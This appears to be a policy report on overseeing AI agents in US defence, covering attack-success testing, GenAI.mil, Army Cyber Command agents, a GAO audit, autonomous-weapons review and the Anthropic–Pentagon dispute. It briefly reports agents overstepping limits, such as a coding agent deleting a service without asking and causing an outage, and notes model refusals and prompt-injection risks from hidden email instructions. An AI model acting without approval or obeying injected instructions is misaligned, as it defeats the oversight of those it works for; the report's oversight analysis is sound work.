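Evidence from test harnesses supports the agencies' decision not to set a fixed limit on attack success, which could have given buyers false confidence. Suppose they had allowed agents to read outside mail if attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested would have passed against the old attacks, which succeeded 11% of the time, but failed against the new ones, which succeeded 81% of the time.

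This is a good reason not to publish one pass mark for every agent, but an organisation can still set its own conditions, and some of them don't depend on a benchmark. The depot could require that staff can halt the agent within a minute, or that the dispatch officer catches nine out of ten planted bad releases. It could also count errors during a supervised trial. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of no errors in *n* releases would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at 299. So 299 correct proposals in a row would be good evidence that the agent gets fewer than 1% wrong, and at ten releases a day that takes 30 working days. Showing a rate below 0.1% in the same way takes 2,995 releases without an error, or more than a year.

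The calculation assumes that releases are independent and that conditions stay the same, so the depot would have to restart the count whenever it changed the model. It also measures only ordinary mistakes. An attacker could start writing on the thirty-first day, after thirty quiet ones, so the depot would need a harness result as well.

The Australian manual has no threshold for agents either, but it requires an authorising officer to decide whether to accept a system's risk before the system goes into use. The officer first reviews the security plan, the assessment report and the list of remaining work. For systems up to SECRET, the officer is normally the organisation's chief information security officer, and for TOP SECRET systems it is the head of the Australian Signals Directorate. The officer can refuse, limit what the system does, set an expiry date or withdraw permission later. For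 the depot agent, the officer could authorise stock queries and orders for six months and leave out the release tool. The September update shortened the maximum gap between penetration tests from a year to six months, so new attack results could be ready when the authorisation expired.

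## AI agents in the US military

The Five Eyes agencies advised organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and widen their access in phases. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, applies this advice very differently in two large deployments. On its GenAI.mil platform, any employee can build an agent for unclassified work. At Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks, about ten specialists build the agents and a board decides what each agent may do on its own.

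### Agents that staff build themselves

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to give staff access to commercial AI models. In March 2026 the department added Agent Designer, which runs on Google's Gemini. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent to do it. In its announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, the department offered the tool to all three million personnel "with absolutely no coding experience needed". The agents can carry out multi-step tasks and use various data sources, and their makers can share them with a team for immediate use.

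Pentagon staff built over 103,000 AI agents in less than five weeks and ran 1.1 million sessions with them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one use of one agent by one person, so the average agent had fewer than 11. By mid-April, staff ran about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent. Many agents probably went unused, since a popular one may have thousands of sessions. Weekly use had probably fallen too, since the 1.1 million sessions averaged more than 220,000 a week.

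The number of GenAI.mil users kept growing. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, put it at 1.5 million in June (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). A few weeks later, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, put it at 1.7 million (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By late September, the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

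Stanley gave the latest official count of agents, which was still "more than 100,000". Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, gives more than half a million. The department has not publicly confirmed that figure, and Google, which supplies the tool, has an interest in the larger number. The figure could still be right, since Stanley's count is only a lower bound.

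### What the agents can reach

The agents have approval for data up to Impact Level 5, which covers the most sensitive unclassified information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August, and ChatGPT came with its own way to build custom assistants. The department had also planned to add Claude, until a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

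Some of the most popular agents draft reports on lessons learned, or estimates of what an operation will require. Others describe images or analyse financial data. All these jobs consist of reading material and producing text. It is unclear from public accounts whether any of the agents can send an email, place an order or change a record in another system. Many may be closer to a chatbot with saved instructions and files than to the depot agent. A depot agent that only looked up stock and drafted orders for the storekeeper would need far fewer controls than one that could release shipments.

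An AI agent with read-only access can still produce sensitive information by combining what it reads. In November, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected. Somebody asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer reveals weaknesses that no single document contained. Checking each query separately would not catch this. The depot could reduce this risk by limiting how many of these sources one agent can read.

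### Who checks the work

The person who uses an agent should review its draft before submitting it. Michael said in June that the platform had "guardrails" and clear written policies, and compared them to the rules for using a web browser at work. That comparison fits an employee who misuses the tool on purpose, but it fits less well when hidden instructions in a document mislead an honest employee's agent, or when a colleague receives a shared agent without knowing how it works.

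Michael also said that 50,000 people had signed up for training, one for every 30 users at the time, and that there was a waiting list. The department has not said how many people have completed the training or whether it is required before building an agent.

Staff also have less time to review. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that the department had lost good people through a resignation programme and that the war with Iran had added to its work, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. A short-handed team used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and told him it was their best in five years. Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all such gains. Michael gave the example of a congressional report that takes five hours instead of 200. Five hours leaves little time to check the draft against its sources,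 and invented facts are hard to spot without that check.

### Owners, permissions and records

The platform keeps some record of agents and sessions, since the department can count them. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, praised a test and evaluation team that works on the safety and reliability of AI workflows. An anonymous official told Breaking Defense that the authorisation is based on a framework with "clear operational boundaries", but did not describe them.

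No public statement describes a list of the agents with their owners, data and permissions. Public information also doesn't show who can switch an agent off, what happens to it when its maker changes jobs, or how often its drafts are wrong. The department may well keep such records internally. Australia's security manual calls for a similar register. ServiceNow's *Why the DOW's 100,000 agents need an AI Control Tower*, a sponsored page, asks leaders whether they know what AI is running, who owns it and whether it complies with the rules. These are reasonable questions, though ServiceNow sells software for answering them.

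Reviewing 103,000 agents by hand, at one hour each, would occupy about 50 people for a year, and reviewing half a million would occupy about 250. It would make more sense to review individually only the agents that can change something in another system, and to have one entry in the risk register cover all those that only draft text. This requires the platform to record which tools each agent has.

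### One approval for a changing system

Before a system goes on a US military network, an official must grant it an authority to operate. Broadly, this is a decision that the system meets the safety requirements and that its risk is acceptable, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Push to Rethink ATOs as Continuous Risk Management*.

The approving official assesses people, procedures and technology together for one mission, according to *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University (Carroll, 2026). Another unit that uses the same program with different staff for a different purpose normally needs a separate approval.

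A one-time approval suits a system that stays the same. Suppose a supply depot's AI agent is approved in January, when it can only read mail and look up stock. In March the storekeeper adds an ordering tool, and in May the supplier replaces the model. The January assessment didn't cover the new tool or the new model's resistance to hostile emails. AWS's *Establishing an Agentic AI Cybersecurity & Defense Organization in Department Of War* (2026), a sponsored report, advises officials to define how much risk they will tolerate, and notes that approvals for AI often come with conditions because the systems keep changing. The depot's approval, for example, could require a new decision whenever the depot adds a tool.

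Agent Designer has the same problem on a larger scale. Its agents operate under the platform's approval, while users give them new instructions, data and purposes every day. By Carroll's description, each new mission would normally need its own approval, but no office could process 100,000 approvals. The department therefore has to rely on limits that apply to every agent on the platform, and it has not described those limits.

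The department's main remedy is continuous authority to operate (cATO), which lets a programme able to manage its risks continuously release updates without waiting for a new approval. *cATO Evaluation Criteria* presents this as a higher security standard than the traditional approval. For agents, its value depends on what the programme monitors. A code scan can find a known flaw, but it can't show whether an agent will obey a false instruction in an email.

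Carroll's proposal is closer to what agents need. Once a system meets the most important security requirements, she would replace the rest of the checklist with AI programs that attack the system continuously, like a test harness that runs for the agent's whole life. She accepts that a collection of known weaknesses would itself need protection, and that people may trust automated results too readily.

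The department is also testing agents that write the approval documents. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, Stanley said that approval can take up to two years, by which time a model is out of date. Two years is probably an extreme case. Carroll looked for benchmarks on how long approval takes and found none, either for the whole process or for its stages. Faster paperwork would help if assessors used the time saved to test systems, but it would do harm if nobody read the documents, since Carroll already criticises the process as "compliance theater".

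### The September 2026 software rules

The department's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September. It applies to nearly all of the department's software, except early research and prototypes, and its procedures extend to platforms on which people build programs with little or no code. Its section on AI includes these requirements:

- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
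- Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and review and test it as rigorously as other code.
- Staff may enter non-public information only into AI services that the department has approved, and those services must allow auditing.
- For each "AI-enabled capability", the organisation must identify the risks, set measurable performance benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in operation.
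- Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that they used to generate or test software.

The benchmark rule is the most useful for agents because it continues to apply after approval. The record of models would also help, since it could show an investigator that the depot's model changed in May. But the section mainly governs how people write software with AI. It has no rule on which actions a running agent may take on its own, and it doesn't require a log of each tool call.

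Developers also "remain fully accountable" for the security and correctness of AI-generated code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong. The rule is fair to a professional team that can read the code, but it is harder to apply to a storekeeper who has Agent Designer build an agent from a description. The storekeeper would be accountable for code they can't read, unless someone else counts as the developer, and the instruction doesn't identify who that would be.

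It is also unclear whether the other duties apply to user-built agents. If every such agent is an AI-enabled capability, the department needs over 100,000 sets of benchmarks. The instruction also requires each part of the department to report its software inventory, including custom-developed code, but it is unclear whether the inventory should include agents built by staff.

### Army Cyber Command's agent workforce

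Army Cyber Command began its programme in April 2026 with Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten civilians and service members. In about 45 days, the group built and trained agents to follow human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). By August the command had 17 groups of agents searching the department's network every day, and other agents attacked the network as a test. By October the task force had planned a full cyber protection team of agents.

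In the month the programme began, the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told reporters that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of learning to defend its own AI (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026).

The command treats a new agent much like a new recruit. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* describe most of the steps:

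1. The task force gives the agent a work role, such as data engineer, with a job qualification record.
2. It trains the agent to the standard that it expects of people in that role, and the agent practises in an isolated environment.
3. The agent moves to the Army's part of the network with a small set of permitted actions, under human supervision.
4. Staff check its work and retrain it after mistakes.
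5. A governance board decides whether the agent may do the task without a person.

Every day, Eubank and his colleagues set limits for the agents and ask which risks a person should decide on and which an agent could. In August, people were still responsible for all of these risks. In October, Eubank said all work still had a human in the loop (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

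In August Eubank described people as "in and on the loop", which suggests both that they approve actions beforehand and that they watch and step in afterwards. The daily check-in he described in October, when people go over the agents' work, happens after the agents have acted. That is adequate for an agent that searches a network for intruders, since searching changes little. If an agent could disconnect a computer, a check the next morning would come too late. The command has not said publicly which actions wait for approval.

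The command hasn't published the board's criteria either. Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point", but he didn't say how many tasks they had completed. Without that number, nobody outside the command can judge how often the agents make mistakes. Retraining changes an agent, so the command should restart an agent's task count each time it is retrained.

Checking an agent's output may soon become the slowest part of the work. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If a person needed a tenth of that time to check the result, the check would take 13 days. The command could check only a sample, but then it would need to know which mistakes a sample can miss.

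GenAI.mil depends on the leading commercial models, but Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided them, partly because of their cost and partly because of the lack of AI governance.

| | Agent Designer | Army Cyber Command |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Any of about three million staff | A task force of eight to ten people |
| Scale | 103,000 agents by mid-April 2026 | 17 groups of agents by August 2026 |
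| Typical work | Drafting and analysing documents | Searching and testing networks |
| Human check | The user should review each draft | Staff check in with every team of agents daily |
| Who may allow work without a person | Not public | A governance board |

### Agents that respond to attacks

The Army next plans to let agents act against intruders. Under Project Griffin, it received 108 proposals, narrowed the field to 10 companies and planned to announce awards to two of them on 16 October. The first awards are for software that responds to a threat either within limits that a human operator sets or together with the operator, according to MeriTalk (2026).

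The Army already has a monitoring system, Panoptic Junction, that would feed such responses. The prototype had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, and Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the rate at roughly 90% in October. Neither figure includes the share of harmless activity that the system wrongly flags, and whether an agent should act alone depends on that share.

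Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network has 10,000 connections a day and 10 of them are hostile. The system catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is about 100. An agent that cut off every flagged connection would be right 9 times out of 109, and the other 100 times it would disconnect soldiers and staff. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would make about one such mistake a day, and letting it act would look much more sensible.

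### The costs of waiting and of haste

Delays in approving software can cost lives. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software while known fixes awaited approval. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth now classes slow approvals as operational risks. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, and his colleague Malpass both favour moving fast. Mapes said the department can't spend five to ten years bringing in something new while adversaries move faster.

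Pugh pointed out that enemies will use agents whatever rules the US adopts. An attacker with thousands of agents may move too quickly for a person to approve each response. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the task force, which sends experts to work inside units, has already streamlined work for the 82nd Airborne Division. The task force's agent cut one cyber task at the 101st Airborne from 100 hours to 15. These figures come from the people who built the tools and don't include error rates.

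Refusing staff an approved tool is also risky, because they may use an unapproved one. Brandon Dixon, who runs technology at a security company, told MeriTalk about a hospitality firm whose human resources staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added an AI assistant. GenAI.mil at least keeps such material on a system that the department controls.

The case for caution rests partly on accidents outside the military. According to Breaking Defense, an Amazon coding agent called Kiro reportedly tried to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again. It did so without asking anyone, and the outage lasted 13 hours. In another case, an agent running a vending machine for the Wall Street Journal bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". The second mistake cost little, but both agents were able to act without approval. Military networks also face deliberate attacks,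 and Carroll warns that insecure software can give an enemy a direct route to sabotage a mission or alter its data.

The argument for speed mostly supports delivering software to users sooner. It gives much less reason to drop the check on what an agent does after delivery. Although users should not have to wait two years for a fix to a known fault, a report to Congress can be held for an extra day while somebody reads its sources.

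Cyber defence is the hard case because a delay of minutes may let an attacker spread. Eubank said the question there is whether people are "ready to let the agent actually take action". One possible compromise is to limit the agent to temporary responses. It could disconnect a suspicious computer for 15 minutes, alert an operator and restore the connection unless the operator extended the block. Each false alarm would then interrupt a soldier's work for 15 minutes. However, an attacker who learned the rule could trigger false alarms to keep a unit offline, so the Army would also need to cap how many computers the agent could block at once.

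## The 2026 audit of ten Pentagon AI projects

The Department of Defense publishes little about how it checks the agents on GenAI.mil or at Army Cyber Command. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, can question the officials in charge. On 14 October 2026 it published a review of how the department applies Responsible AI, its approach to safe and trustworthy AI.

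### The ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, satellite imagery and weapons of mass destruction. The ten answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

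An article in Russian by an Azerbaijani news agency, Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), describes most of the projects:

| Who runs it | What the AI is for |
|---|---|
| Army | Sensors on the planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle find and track enemy drones |
| Navy | Uncrewed vessels recognise targets automatically |
| Special Operations Command | A system called CHAOS lets air and sea drones from different makers work together |
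| Intelligence agencies | Software finds military objects in satellite images and video |
| Space Force | Software looks for threats in orbit, including disguised weapons among ordinary debris |
| Cyber Command | AI agents bring data for cyber operations into one interface built on a language model |
| Marine Corps | A network of AI agents helps battalions and smaller units make decisions, including when they have lost contact with headquarters |

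Most of these projects find targets or help people decide what to do. Only the last two use AI agents, and by this description both inform people and leave the action to them. The Marine Corps project would still be hard to control from a distance, because a unit without a link to headquarters has no remote approver or central log. Any checks on its agents must therefore run on equipment the unit carries.

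GAO cautions that the ten answers can't represent the whole department. The sample was not random, because each part of the department reported on one project, so a small agency counted as much as the Army. Officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Even with a random sample, if three of the ten gave a certain answer, the share across the department could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval), or between 25 and 246 of the 378. The answers also predate GenAI.mil, which opened about four months after the survey closed.

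### What the officials answered

GAO compared the projects with six tenets from a memo that the deputy defence secretary signed in May 2021. The tenets cover governance, users' trust in a system, how the department develops and buys it, the requirements it must meet, cooperation with allies and other partners, and the workforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are in a memo and are "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

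| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements in line with the tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

The six project teams that identified risks had made a start on a risk register, while the other four had nothing to put in one. Any system that recognises targets has risks in use, because an enemy can hide or disguise the targets. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the empty lists.

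The answers about requirements are also easy to misread. KJZZ reports that the requirements "weren't aligned" with the tenets, which suggests a conflict. EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched the tenets, which could mean only that nobody had written requirements based on them. The second reading is more likely, since all ten projects had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet.

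A missing requirement still matters when the department buys a system, because requirements tell the supplier what to deliver and the testers what to test. Suppose the Army wants its drone-tracking sensors to show the crew a confidence level for each detection. If the requirements don't include this, the supplier can leave it out, and adding it later will probably cost more. The Air Force told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny. Buyers should ask for that information before signing the contract, as Singapore's guidance on agents also advises.

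The three officials who did not know about monitoring may have expected another team to run the system after delivery, which is the ownership gap that developers at IBM described. In target recognition, this gap would leave a serious fault undetected. A model that finds 90% of enemy vehicles in tests may find far fewer after the enemy changes its camouflage, and a soldier who looks only at the vehicles it marks will not see the ones it misses. Somebody has to keep checking a sample of the images in which the system found nothing.

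The department's software instruction of September 2026 now requires organisations to keep monitoring each "AI-enabled capability" while it is in operation, so "don't know" should no longer be an acceptable answer from the projects it covers.

### Three people and a council

Officials told GAO that more access to expertise on the tenets would help them. Much of that expertise should come from the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, credits the division with building assessment tools, issuing the department's policy on generative AI and leading attack tests on the most advanced models.

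In 2023 a memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three. Each military service and agency implements the Responsible AI tenets itself, so the three staff don't have to inspect all 378 projects, but the services still depend on them for guidance and tools. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025 and now comes under the under secretary for research and engineering.

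The council that brings the department's parts together on Responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 to August 2025. Officials attributed this to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that joint work could have eased. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

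A 2022 plan divided the whole effort into 64 tasks, 29 of which were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The same article reports that Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained at a 2025 hearing that the department suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, and the department did not reply when NPR asked when it would.

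GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, these were to define which organisations handle particular duties in AI collaboration and to give someone a deadline for identifying the department's AI workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the department could not fully identify its AI workers. Without knowing which of its staff work on AI, the department can hardly judge whether ten Responsible AI specialists are enough.

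These fixes to the office are sensible, but they would not directly change any of the ten projects. The council could meet every month and a project could still go into service without a monitoring plan. A stronger remedy would be to require every project, before its system goes into use, to name the person who will monitor it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would probably see such a rule as one more delay. In a speech in January he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department's theory is that Responsible AI speeds up adoption because people take up systems they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should count as the same thing as operationally effective AI. Daniels has a strong case on target recognition, since a system that mistakes farm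 vehicles for tanks is both militarily ineffective and dangerous to civilians. But GAO's survey covered organisation and procedure, and its counts don't show whether projects with more oversight worked better or reached soldiers sooner.

### Tools for recording risk

The teams without a list of risks could have used the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023. The toolkit is a voluntary process that takes a project team through assessments from design to use. Its later stages cover keeping records, so that people can trace how the team made a decision, and continuous monitoring of the system in service. A team that had completed the toolkit would therefore have had an answer to GAO's question about monitoring.

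The Defense AI Guide on Risk, released with the toolkit, is also voluntary. It sorts the factors behind a risk into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability groups. These groups are broader than the nine headings in the UK government's toolkit and much broader than the categories in Singapore's register. They could help a commander notice that a targeting error might offend an ally, but they are less likely to lead the Marine Corps team to ask which tools its agents can use and whose messages they read.

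The toolkit outlasted the change of administration in January 2025. Johnson's biography, which uses the name Department of War adopted in September 2025, describes the toolkit as a focal point of one part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The risk guide has no similar public endorsement, so its current status is less clear.

Availability may be a bigger obstacle than status. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Many targeting systems use secret data, and a team can't enter details of a classified weapon in an assessment form on an unclassified website. Putting the toolkit on the classified networks would probably help such teams more than another council meeting would.

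### Approving a weapon and checking an action

Autonomous weapons have a stricter rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

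The reviewers consider whether:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force
- the weapon will stay within the time and area that the commander intended
- the department has adequate plans for testing it, or, before fielding, adequate results
- the weapon is lawful

The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

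Few of the ten projects would necessarily need this review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, so software that marks vehicles on a screen for a soldier to choose from would normally be exempt. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so Cyber Command's agents would not need the review even if they began to attack networks without human approval.

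A review of this kind approves a system, whereas a pre-action check judges one proposed action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials approve software that identifies 2,000 vehicles a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. They have accepted about ten errors a day without knowing which identifications will be wrong. Only a check at the time of each identification can catch these errors, for example a fixed rule that refuses any target inside a protected area, or an operator who looks at each image. At ten seconds an image, one operator would need about five and a half hours a day, and people who approve long runs of requests become careless, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

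One requirement in the directive comes close to a check on each action. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area must break it off or get further input from an operator. This is a fixed rule like the depot's rule for orders, but it limits place and time instead of price. Like the depot's rule, it can't be used to check whether the vehicle inside the area is the right one.

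Like an authority to operate, a weapons review can go out of date when the system changes. Hegseth's 28 September memo on drone defences bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is reasonable for hardware, but with AI somebody would have to decide whether each new model version is a material change, ideally after rerunning the tests.

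The same memo gives every approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for appeals. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and ExecutiveGov mentions no matching duty for anyone who approves one. These are good rules for preventing needless delay, but they put the pressure on officials who refuse a doubtful system.

Directive 3000.09 was evidently still the reference point in the summer of 2026. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating its definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That definition determines which systems go to the senior reviewers. The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

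### Who owns the risk in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its rules in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. A JSP, or joint service publication, applies across the ministry and the armed forces, and staff must follow the part labelled a directive. JSP 936 is therefore more binding than the American tenets, but like Directive 3000.09 it is internal policy, not law.

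Each main part of the UK Ministry of Defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is responsible for how that part applies the policy. In October 2025, a year after the arrangement began, these officers published a progress report, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Under its 2022 plan, the Pentagon similarly required each part of the department to name a Responsible AI lead, and CDAO officials told GAO that this was one of the first pieces of work to be completed.

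The main difference is the authority behind the named person. A British senior officer can cite a directive when a project ignores the policy, while an American lead has a memo that Czyz says the department "signaled" people should follow. The American projects have, however, had an outside audit. GAO's ten survey answers are a small sample, but they are stronger evidence than a progress report by the officers responsible for the progress.

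Even when a senior officer has been named, each row of the register also needs an owner closer to the system, like the head of dispatch at the depot. An officer who answers for the whole Army's use of AI can't decide whether ten wrong identifications a day are acceptable for one vehicle. The senior officer's job is to make sure that every row has such an owner.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn some of these policies into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for 2027 on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons the same summer, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

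Neither chamber's version is final. While negotiators were still working on a joint text, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House committee, predicted that a major reform in both versions might not survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. That reform, which would let the services repair more of their own equipment, is unrelated to AI, but the Senate panel's AI rules could also change or be dropped.

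Relations between Congress and the Pentagon are also poor. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration. One current dispute concerns the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September. The department wants to establish it by October 2027 and is asking Congress for powers over what it buys. Support for the command in the defence bill looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

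The bill would be an obvious place for the orders that GAO asked Congress to consider. Congress could also write a review like the one in Directive 3000.09 into law, so that no defence secretary could remove it by memo. But the definition of autonomous weapons is already in dispute, and it would be much harder to correct in a statute.

Funding comes through a separate spending bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee's version has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for a group that supports drone development and purchases. If each of the seven empty Responsible AI posts cost $300,000 a year, filling them would cost $2.1 million a year, less than a thousandth of that $3 billion.

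## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over rules of use

The ten projects in GAO's survey had to follow only the department's own policy. In 2026 the department and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, disagreed over whether a supplier could add its own rules. Anthropic would not let the department use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts have since ruled on the exclusion under different laws and reached opposite results.

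### Two limits and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department had Claude Gov, a version for national security work that it used through other companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always contained the two limits. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later an agreement worth up to $200 million.

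The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording by email from December. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

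Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5pm on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that normally goes to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

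Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that already relied on it, including the department, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

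### The department's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who allows the wrong use of force, but not a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department also said in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

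The department also feared, based on three pieces of evidence, that a model might fail during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. In 2025, Claude had also refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

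The phone call is the strongest of the three, since no commander wants to ask a supplier for permission while an attack is under way. But it concerned exceptions to two limits, and most operations involve neither. The other two are weaker because Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and the health agency had been using the commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov.

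Michael repeated his argument on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he argues that the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a model they can't use for weapons development or battlefield management is a risk to the supply chain. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had in fact allowed weapons development. Michael may have been referring to Anthropic's stricter commercial terms, which could bind a contractor that bought Claude on the open market.

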